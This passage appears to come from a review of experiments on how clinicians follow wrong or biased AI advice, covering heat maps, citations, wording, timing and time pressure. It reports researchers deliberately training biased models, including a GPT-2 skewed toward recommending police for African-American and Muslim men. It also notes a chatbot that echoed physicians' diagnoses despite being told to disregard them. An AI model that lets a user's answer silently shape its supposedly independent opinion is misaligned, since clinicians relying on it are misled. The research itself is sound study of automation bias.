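The JAMA trial of biased models tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice when a model's prediction is based on bad reasons. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomized 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each survey had nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting disease that narrows the airways. A patient could have more than one of these conditions.

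In six of the vignettes, an AI model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. 231 clinicians saw only the scores, and the other 226 also saw a heat map on the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. Both groups judged three vignettes with a standard model and three with a biased one, without knowing which was which. The trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, gives the false rule for each diagnosis.

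| Diagnosis | The biased model always gave a high score when |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

Each clinician saw only one of these biased models, and the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

The researchers meant the biased heat maps to be easy to recognize as wrong. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the models focused only on areas of the X-ray unrelated to the condition. The University of Michigan published an example in which the pneumonia model highlights bones outside the lungs, because bone density is a clue to age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

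The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0% that clinicians achieved without AI.

| Model | Scores only (95% confidence interval) | Scores and heat maps (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

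Accuracy on the affected diagnosis may have fallen by much more than 11.3 points. The registry entry defines accuracy as the share of all assessments that are correct, and clinicians made three per patient. If the false rule changed only one of the three, an average drop of 11.3 points means a drop of about 34 points on that one.

The Hospitalist reports that the loss of accuracy without heat maps came mainly from lower specificity. This is consistent with the false rules, which could only make a model report too much disease. The trial therefore provides little evidence about missed diseases. Its heat maps were also unlikely to expose them, because scores of 50 or below had no heat map.

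### What an interval from −2.7 to 7.2 leaves open

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm, but their data are compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one. At the top of the confidence interval, heat maps would recover 7.2 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to biased advice, or nearly two-thirds. At the bottom, they would make the loss about a quarter larger.

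An interval that includes zero means only that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. To show that heat maps make no practical difference, they would need to choose a benefit too small to matter, such as 2 points, and get an interval entirely between −2 and 2. This trial's interval is about 10 points wide. If the true benefit is 2.3 points, a trial would need more than 4,000 clinicians, roughly nine times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

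A benefit of 11.3 points, which would have cancelled the harm completely, lies well outside the interval. Clinicians who saw both biased scores and heat maps were still clearly less accurate than clinicians with no AI, so a hospital could not have relied on these heat maps as its main protection against a biased model.

A small benefit could still be worth having. If the estimates are right, AI without heat maps would lower average accuracy if more than about one vignette in five came with biased scores, while AI with heat maps would do so above about one in three. That difference could also be due to chance. The heat maps seem to have helped about as much with the standard model as with the biased ones, which looks more like a slight general benefit than like clinicians spotting bad reasons.

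The participants may also have been poorly suited to reading the heat maps. They were clinicians who decide on treatment, with a median age of 34, and the researchers acknowledge that others might understand the explanations better.

### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

Another American experiment tested 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. They read eight chest X-rays, looking at each one before seeing advice from a fictitious AI. Two of the eight suggestions, chosen at random for each physician, were wrong. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw another patient's X-ray, which the AI had supposedly judged similar.

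| | Box on the X-ray | Example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis after right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, boxes clearly led to more correct diagnoses than example images did. When it was wrong, the two groups did about equally badly. Physicians with boxes were less accurate on four of the eight X-rays with wrong advice and more accurate on the other four. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that, on these X-rays, boxes could have made physicians between 11 percentage points less accurate and 6 points more accurate than example images did. The researchers acknowledge that they may have had too few wrong suggestions to detect a difference.

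With either kind of explanation, physicians spent less than a second longer on wrong advice than on right advice. If the explanations had made them suspicious, they would probably have slowed down to look again.

The researchers also found that boxes led physicians to agree with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, and interpreted this as physicians relying on the AI without checking its advice. Their measure combines how often physicians agreed with how long they took. A box takes less time to read than a second X-ray, and physicians with boxes were only slightly less accurate after wrong advice. Much of the effect with wrong advice could therefore come from faster reading rather than from boxes persuading physicians who would otherwise have disagreed.

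All the advice in this experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't show whether boxes or example images are better or worse than no explanation. The AI's stated confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, so it couldn't help clinicians spot errors.

The explanations also differed from those in the JAMA trial, where the heat maps came from the biased models and showed what those models were using. Here, three radiologists chose the examples and drew the boxes. An expert who has to illustrate a wrong diagnosis will naturally choose the part of the image that most resembles it, so the physician sees the best available evidence for the error and no faulty reasoning that would expose it.

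### Heat maps and attitude videos for mammogram readers

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) included a group that received no explanations. The researchers asked 92 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each breast on 15 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from a real AI, but the researchers had invented them and made 8 of the 30 wrong. Six were off by one category and two were off by two categories.

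The researchers randomly assigned participants to seven groups and compared three of them to test the explanations. One group had no explanation, one could open a heat map, and one could open a heat map and a bar chart. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps to show the areas most likely to be abnormal. The bar charts showed how much features such as a lump's shape and the patient's age had supposedly influenced the AI.

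The other four groups saw all the explanations and were used to test the effect of attitudes to AI. Before starting, one group watched a video about what AI can do for medical diagnosis, one watched a video about its pitfalls, one watched a video covering both, and one watched no video.

Across all the groups, radiologists chose the correct category for 78% of breasts when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected their errors. Overall, the radiologists were right 64% of the time and the fake AI 73%.

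Every participant saw wrong suggestions on the same eight breasts, so part of the 50-point gap may be because those images were harder. This matters less for comparing the groups, which all saw the same images and suggestions.

The study, described in its title as a pilot, was too small to rule out a useful benefit from explanations. If the groups were equal, each had about 13 radiologists, who together made about 105 decisions on wrong suggestions. At that size, a 12-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance.

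The way participants used the explanations suggests why they might not have helped. Where a heat map was available, radiologists opened it in 83% of cases, but kept it open for only 13% of their reading time, or about ten seconds. The most common sequence was to open the heat map before the AI's suggestion. They seem to have used the heat map to decide where to look, and it couldn't make them doubt a suggestion they hadn't seen yet.

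Radiologists looked at the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. Those who opened the charts more often were more accurate, but that may be because they were more careful readers.

Taking more time was not enough to protect radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. Those who looked at a wrong suggestion and still chose the correct category took an average of 89 seconds per mammogram, compared with about 79 seconds for all mammograms. Those who looked at a suggestion that was too high and also chose too high a category took longer, at 113 seconds. Some of them presumably spent the time looking for signs that would justify the AI's answer.

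More scepticism would not necessarily have helped either. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time. A video that made them reject more suggestions at random would have lowered their accuracy, because most of the suggestions were right. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 71% had never used AI or CAD software, so specialists might have been right more often when they disagreed.

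### Why right advice alone cannot settle the question

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, the follow-up to the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, compared the same advice with and without marks showing where the condition was. All the advice was correct, so the study can test whether the marks help physicians benefit from good advice, but not whether they help physicians reject bad advice.

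The invented figures below show why one result does not imply the other. Marks might help physicians check the advice, or they might just make any advice more convincing.

| What the marks do | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Help physicians check the advice | Rises by 10 points | Rises by 10 points |
| Make all advice more convincing | Rises by 10 points | Falls by 10 points |

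An experiment that gives clinicians only correct advice measures just the first column of figures, which is the same in both rows. A developer could run such an experiment, find a 10-point benefit, and describe the explanations as a safeguard even though they make clinicians more likely to follow the system's errors.

A proper test of whether explanations help clinicians catch an error needs both wrong advice and an explanation that could expose it as wrong. The intensive-care simulation lacked such explanations, because it showed the same ones beside safe and unsafe doses.

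### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chatbots and other text-based assistants often cite sources to justify an answer. This is close to what the FDA describes, because a clinician can read the source and judge whether it supports the recommendation. Chanda and colleagues studied how 46 physicians used such citations.

CORA is an AI assistant that answers multiple-choice questions about skin disease. It searches a collection of clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, and a language model rates whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. If they aren't, CORA rewrites its search and tries again, up to twice. A second language model then chooses an answer using the best passages and lists the ones it used. The researchers tested physicians only on questions for which the passages were rated sufficient.

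Each physician answered a question alone and then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. Before they could revise their own answer, they had to judge whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought that answer was right. The display highlighted the relevant sentences but did not name the guideline or textbook, so that the source's reputation would not influence their judgment.

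CORA's citations were a useful guide to whether its answers were right. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most of the physicians thought at least one cited passage supported the answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. These percentages imply that CORA got 24 questions wrong, 11 of them with apparent support. A physician who rejected every answer without apparent support would have avoided the other 13 mistakes, but would also have rejected 25 right answers.

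The physicians' decisions closely followed the citations. The table covers only cases in which CORA contradicted a physician and one of them was right.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

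Physicians resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time overall, but the rate varied greatly with whether they thought a passage supported the wrong answer. They gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought one did, and almost never when they saw no support.

The same table can also be used to measure how well physicians told right advice from wrong. Without apparent support, they switched to 34% of CORA's right answers and abandoned their own right answers for 8% of its wrong ones. With apparent support, the figures were 77% and 65%. Physicians who saw support followed CORA much more often, but the gap between how often they followed its right and wrong answers was 12 percentage points, compared with 26 without support.

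Chanda and colleagues think a passage usually seems to support a wrong answer because it covers the right subject without establishing the point in question. Suppose the question is how to treat acne in a pregnant woman, and an assistant recommends the antibiotic doxycycline, citing a guideline that lists it as effective for moderate acne. The passage is accurate and about the right drug and disease, but it doesn't mention pregnancy, during which doctors generally avoid the drug.

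The researchers argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. That is probably correct in most cases, but the questions came from medical examinations, and an answer key can be mistaken or out of date, so the passage may have been right in a few of the 23 cases.

### Why the fall from 92% to 34.8% is only an association

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 92% and 34.8%, even with so few cases, because the 95% confidence intervals (79% to 100% and 17% to 53%) do not overlap. But the intervals are wide, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

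It is also unclear whether the citations caused the difference. The errors were CORA's own, so the researchers did not control which wrong answers had convincing citations. Wrong answers supported by a relevant passage may also have been more plausible, and physicians might have found them tempting even without a citation. Physicians may already have been unsure about the kinds of questions that lead a language model to a plausible mistake.

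Physicians' decisions may have influenced their ratings of the passages, as well as the reverse. They rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have read the passages more generously. They were instructed to keep the two judgments separate, but people often find that hard.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and suggest an experiment that would overcome them. Researchers would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only match its subject, passages that contradict it, or no citations at all. They could then measure how much a merely relevant passage adds to the harm of a wrong answer. An experiment the paper cites suggests that it might add some. In that experiment, people without medical training said they trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations,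 even if the researchers had chosen the citations at random.

The study was in some ways a favourable test of citations, because physicians had to assess every passage before they could change their answer, and highlighting made the relevant sentences hard to miss. Many doctors on a busy shift would not open the source. They could be easier to mislead than the physicians in this study if the mere presence of a citation reassures them, but the effect could be smaller if they ignore citations.

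### Three ways an explanation can fail

Clinicians may not understand the explanation. Jabbour, quoted by the University of Michigan, says they have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who sees highlighted bones on an X-ray needs to know that the colours show what influenced the score, not where the disease is. They must then work out that the model has probably estimated the patient's age, and that it has treated age as proof of pneumonia. The heat map shows none of these steps. Someone unfamiliar with heat maps could easily take the odd colours for a technical quirk.

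Accurate advice can also come with odd-looking heat maps. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists found a heat map unintuitive because it mostly highlighted the border between a tumour and the surrounding tissue, while they concentrated on the tumour itself. The heat map alone did not improve their accuracy, but a heat map together with the AI's level of certainty raised it by 2.8%. Radiologists who have learned that an accurate system can highlight unexpected areas have less reason to be suspicious when a faulty system does the same.

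An explanation can also persuade clinicians of a wrong answer, because most explanations present only what favours the answer. The citation study fits this pattern. The antidepressant experiment gives it weak support, since clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a list of facts about the patient. Training clinicians to read explanations better might not solve this, since the physicians in the citation study read the passages, gave a considered opinion of them, and were still misled.

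Explanations don't always persuade people to follow wrong advice. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations made people accept more right advice but not more wrong advice. In the JAMA trial, the estimated effect of heat maps on biased advice was slightly favourable. But if clinicians like an explanation, or agree with the AI more often when they see it, a hospital can't tell from this whether the explanation will make them accept more wrong advice.

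The third problem is that an explanation shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but not whether the output was correct. In the mammogram experiment with 92 radiologists, most of the wrong suggestions were one category too high or too low. A heat map can highlight the right lump without showing that it belongs in category 3 instead of 4. Likewise, a brighter mark on one of the harmless vessel loops in the brain-scan experiment would not have shown radiologists whether it was an aneurysm.

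*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study, describes a similar limit. Ten radiologists used explanations of an AI that assessed how far a cancer had spread. In interviews, they said one type of explanation let them check individual lesions and notice errors there, but not assess how the AI had got from the lesions to its overall staging. They most trusted another type, which was closer to their own clinical reasoning but took more mental effort to use. The study recorded radiologists' opinions of the explanations, not how many errors they caught, and the type they trusted most may not be the best at exposing mistakes.

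The remedy depends on why the explanation failed. If clinicians do not understand heat maps, developers can train them or choose a simpler display. If the explanation is persuasive but one-sided, the system could also show the evidence against its answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing assistants that warn when a search has found little, or that distinguish sources that prove the answer from sources that only cover the same subject. If an explanation only shows a location, clinicians need something to compare that area with, such as similar lesions with known outcomes. However, similar images did not improve accuracy in the skin-cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues.

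## Whether the timing, wording and setting of the advice change the harm

If explanations don't reliably expose an AI's errors, hospitals can still change when and how clinicians receive its advice. Training alone may not be enough, since errors in the advice lowered physicians' scores in Qazi's trial even though they had taken a 20-hour course. But changes that lead clinicians to follow wrong advice less often may also reduce the benefit they get from correct advice.

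### Instructions and flags in mental-health emergencies

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested the wording of advice on 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. They chose between sending medical help and calling the police, which they were instructed to do only if they believed the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion between participants, so the same summary could describe a white man or an African-American man.

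One group worked without AI. The others received advice from either an unbiased or a biased version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the biased version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants received the advice as an instruction, for example to call the police. Others saw only a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence.

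The table gives odds ratios for clinicians. A ratio above 1 means that they were more likely to call the police.

| Advice | African-American men compared with white men | Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | Effect of the AI suggesting the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
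| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |

Clinicians working alone showed no detectable bias, and neither did those who saw biased flags. Those who received biased instructions were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men.

The wording matters because an instruction makes the decision for the clinician, while a flag is a claim about the patient that the clinician can check against the rest of the summary. But wording was not the only difference between the two versions, because when the model favoured medical help, the instruction group saw a recommendation to send it and the flag group saw nothing.

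Flags also seem to have weakened the influence of unbiased advice. Suppose a clinician would call the police in 30% of cases when the AI does not suggest it. At the measured odds ratios, an unbiased instruction to call the police would raise that to about 54%, and an unbiased flag would raise it to about 40%. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that clinicians benefit less from good advice when it comes as a flag. Flags had no detectable effect on participants without clinical expertise, whether the flags were biased or not.

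It is unclear why clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, flags might offer much less protection against a system that makes only occasional errors. The experiment shows that wording can limit an unfair pattern across many decisions, but because the calls had no correct answers, it does not show whether wording helps a clinician reject a particular wrong answer.

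### Less directive advice on sepsis

Sivaraman and colleagues also expected less directive advice to help, but their results suggest the opposite. Their sepsis experiment tested three formats: a single recommendation, treatments to avoid, and two or three options to consider.

Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. The difference between a single recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant. No format was significantly better or worse than having no AI, so the experiment does not show that the less directive formats did harm.

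Seeing a single recommendation may have left physicians with more attention for the patient. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of them had seen only one recommendation. Some of those who saw several options found the conflicting suggestions frustrating.

These results do not directly contradict those on crisis calls, because a flag for violence describes the patient and leaves the choice of action open, while a list of options still names treatments. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for those who had not seen it, and they did so about as readily when the options were poor. Offering more choices does not reliably make clinicians more independent.

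### Results kept in the record or deleted

Some radiologists in the brain-scan experiment felt legally compelled to follow up anything the AI had marked. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping a record of the AI's result affects radiologists' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The researchers analysed the results of only five radiologists because the sixth had doubted the cover story.

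The fictitious AI labeled four cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal, and was right about the other 78 cases. In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved. In two others, they said the results would be kept on file. In one of those two, the display also drew a box around any area the AI marked as suspicious. The table covers only the 12 planted errors.

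| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Unnecessary follow-up when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong results did considerable harm in every session with AI. Deleting the results significantly reduced unnecessary follow-up (p = 0.03) but not missed cancers (p = 0.13). Adding the box significantly reduced missed cancers (p = 0.04) but not unnecessary follow-up (p = 0.19).

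These improvements come from very few decisions. Five radiologists reading eight images make 40 decisions per session, so the fall from 86.0% to 80.5% amounts to about two decisions. The fall in missed cancers with the box amounts to two or three decisions out of 20.

The benefit of the box is especially uncertain because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times. The missed cancers also had no box, since the AI had called those images normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones, but practice could explain the improvement equally well.

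Neither change appears to have reduced the benefit radiologists got from correct advice. Correct results improved their accuracy in all three sessions with AI, and they detected more of the correctly flagged cancers with the box than without it. The order of the sessions is a problem for that comparison too.

Deleting the AI's results would make it harder for a hospital to discover how often the system was wrong, or whether its radiologists were following the errors. The experiment could not measure this drawback. The legal risk in the experiment was also imaginary, and radiologists who could really be sued for overruling the AI might respond more strongly to a permanent record.

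### Who answers for the decision

In their 2026 paper *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned physicians to different explicitly stated divisions of responsibility between clinicians and the AI's developers. They analysed results from 96 physicians, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from China's medical licensing examination, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

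One group was a control, another had full responsibility, and a third shared responsibility equally with the developers. The fourth group, called "dynamic", saw reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

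The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that doctors will catch more errors if they alone are responsible. The equal group's lower accuracy could be due to chance, but its confidence matched its accuracy significantly less well.

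The experiment does not show whether any of these arrangements protects against wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and did not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. The reminders don't seem to have worked by making physicians more resistant to the AI's advice. The dynamic and equal groups both agreed with the AI more and changed more diagnoses than the other two groups, yet one ended up with the highest accuracy and the other with the lowest.

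Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, while a reminder at the moment of disagreement led them to check more carefully. They did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so this explanation remains a guess. Reminders could lose their effect if physicians saw them every day.

### Before or after the clinician's own reading

In the skin-lesion experiments, everyone made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so there was no comparison group to show how much this protected them from wrong advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

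The researchers compared accuracy with right and wrong advice on the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, where the correct answer was most certain.

| When the AI's output appeared | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 96% | 62% |
| After the radiologist's own reading | 94% | 66% |

Reading the image before seeing the AI's output was associated with accuracy 4 points higher when the AI was wrong and 2 points lower when it was right. With so few radiologists, chance could explain either difference. If both are real, reading first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. Across all findings it was wrong about 6% of the time, so showing its output with the image would give higher accuracy on average, though it would not necessarily be safer if the rare errors were serious.

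The veterinary radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's output seem to have avoided errors mainly by ignoring it. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Their final accuracy was therefore close to what they would have achieved alone. Answering first does not always make people keep their answers, since the dermatologists in the experiment by Maron and colleagues also answered first but changed their minds much more often. Having to reopen a list of 33 findings may have discouraged the radiologists from making changes.

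The display provides further evidence that early advice has more influence. A red triangle appeared beside any finding the AI scored at 60% or higher. At that threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the output with the image, and by 11 points among those who read the image first. The second group rarely revised their readings, so most of their jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. Only the extra 13 points in the first group look like an effect of the triangle.

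This effect came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. When the AI flagged a critical finding, radiologists reported it about equally often whether they saw the output at once (67%) or after their own reading (65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings. The group that saw the output at once was also more inclined to ask for a second opinion when it disagreed with the AI. In practice, those second opinions might catch some of the errors counted in the accuracy figures.

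Making radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's advice did not lengthen the task. These radiologists called the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance. If a hospital adopted this order, its radiologists might stop looking at the AI's output.

### A chatbot's first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question with a chatbot. Seventy American physicians diagnosed up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. The chatbot gave the first opinion for 27 physicians. The other 43 answered first, and their initial answers also served as the measure of unaided performance.

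Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they saw the chatbot's opinion second and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the chatbot's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The trial had no planted errors, so it does not isolate the effect of wrong advice. Because the chatbot alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, whichever order makes physicians follow its advice more will tend to look better. Among physicians who answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they used the chatbot and fell in 12. Some of those 12 cases may have involved wrong advice, but in others physicians could have misunderstood or misapplied good advice.

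The physician's answer can also influence the chatbot's. In a sample of 58 cases, the chatbot's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the chatbot did, even though it was instructed to disregard the physician's answer. The chatbot may therefore repeat a physician's mistake in what appears to be an independent second opinion. Software could prevent this by having the chatbot complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and showing that analysis only after the physician has answered.

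### Ten seconds to read a slide

The FDA expects automation bias to be worse when clinicians are short of time. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) with 28 pathology experts, 25 of them qualified pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI's estimate. In each round, they read half the images with a ten-second countdown.

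The estimate helps determine whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. Participants replaced a right answer with a wrong one after wrong advice in 38 of 560 readings, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake after right advice in 29.

Wrong advice overturned a right answer in 19 of 280 readings both with and without the countdown. In those readings, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With only 19 readings in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

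There is better evidence that time pressure made participants rely more on the AI in general. The later report, *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), and the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The AI seems to have improved accuracy at least as much when time was short. It reduced the average error from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points with the countdown, and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it. Giving pathologists longer might therefore reduce their use of good estimates as well as bad ones.

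The participants appeared to distinguish good estimates from bad ones to some extent. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 in their final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference would probably appear without any influence from the AI, because someone whose first estimate was far off is likely to do better on a second attempt, and so move closer to an accurate AI estimate by coincidence. For the same reason, some of the 38 overturned answers may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings made weeks apart.

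A countdown on each image also differs from the time pressure pathologists usually face. They usually have many samples to finish by a deadline, and can hurry through the easy ones to spend longer on a difficult one. The countdown prevented this, but a ten-second limit on each of 20 images cannot reproduce the fatigue of a long working day.

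## What the experiments can and cannot say about ordinary practice

These experiments differ from a working day in several ways besides the countdown on the screen. Participants see far more errors than most systems make. They read a few cases with an unfamiliar tool, and no patient depends on the answer. They often have less information than usual and no colleague to ask. Some of these differences probably exaggerate the harm from relying on AI, while others probably hide part of it. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of this harm comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

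### Error rates in experiments and in use

Experimenters have usually made between a quarter and a half of the advice wrong. How realistic that is depends on the task. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the study of Swedish primary care, ECG machines were wrong in 7% of cases where they reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and in 34% of cases where they reported atrial flutter, a related disorder.

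The error rate of a single system can vary just as widely. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* describes a model whose advice was wrong in 2.3% of readings in a trial with pathologists. In a separate test on consecutive patients, the same model wrongly predicted whether lung cancer had spread to the lymph nodes for 103 of 386 patients (27%). Systems can also do worse in hospitals than their developers reported. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a sepsis model that scored 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 its vendor had reported, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

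Where AI errors are rarer in practice than in the experiments, the experiments overstate the total harm. But they may understate the harm from each error, because people who often see a system fail have reason to distrust it, as the lung-cancer experiment with two AI systems suggested.

### The share of bad advice that cancels the benefit

A hospital choosing whether to use a system needs to know whether the gains from good advice outweigh the losses from bad advice. The JAMA trial of biased models allows a rough calculation. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a biased one. If a share *x* of cases comes from the biased model, the average effect is zero when

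$$2.9(1-x) = 11.3x, \qquad x = \frac{2.9}{2.9+11.3} \approx 20\%$$

With heat maps, the gain was 4.4 points and the loss 9.1, so the break-even share is 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%. Judging by the trial's confidence intervals, the break-even share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48% with heat maps and from about 6% to 35% without them.

These percentages are shares of cases scored by the biased model, not error rates. The 2.9-point gain already reflects any harm from the standard model's own mistakes. The calculation also treats every wrong diagnosis as equally serious.

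A hospital is more likely to use one model with a flaw that affects certain patients, such as the rule that gave everyone aged 80 or over a high score for pneumonia, than to mix two models at random. If the flaw affected one patient in ten, average accuracy would still rise by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3). Managers who monitored only the average would conclude that the system was working, even though clinicians were diagnosing the oldest patients less accurately than they would without it.

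The calculation assumes that clinicians respond to each kind of advice the same way however often they see it. In the trial, a biased model supplied the advice in half of the AI-assisted cases. Clinicians who saw biased advice less often might trust it more and lose more each time. If the loss doubled to 22.6 points, the break-even share would fall from 20% to 11%. But if only 2.3% of cases had biased advice and the gain on the others stayed at 2.9 points, the loss per biased case would have to exceed 100 points to cancel the benefit, which is impossible.

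Wrong advice might also reduce clinicians' accuracy less as they learn more about AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased according to patients' demographics.

### When errors are rare

The lung-pathology trial provides the closest evidence on rare errors. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. They were right 83.2% of the time without AI and 91.7% with it. In 477 pairs, the diagnosis was wrong without AI but right with it, and the reverse was true in 32. Only 12 of those 32, or 0.2% of all pairs, met the researchers' strict definition of harm, in which the pathologist abandons a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

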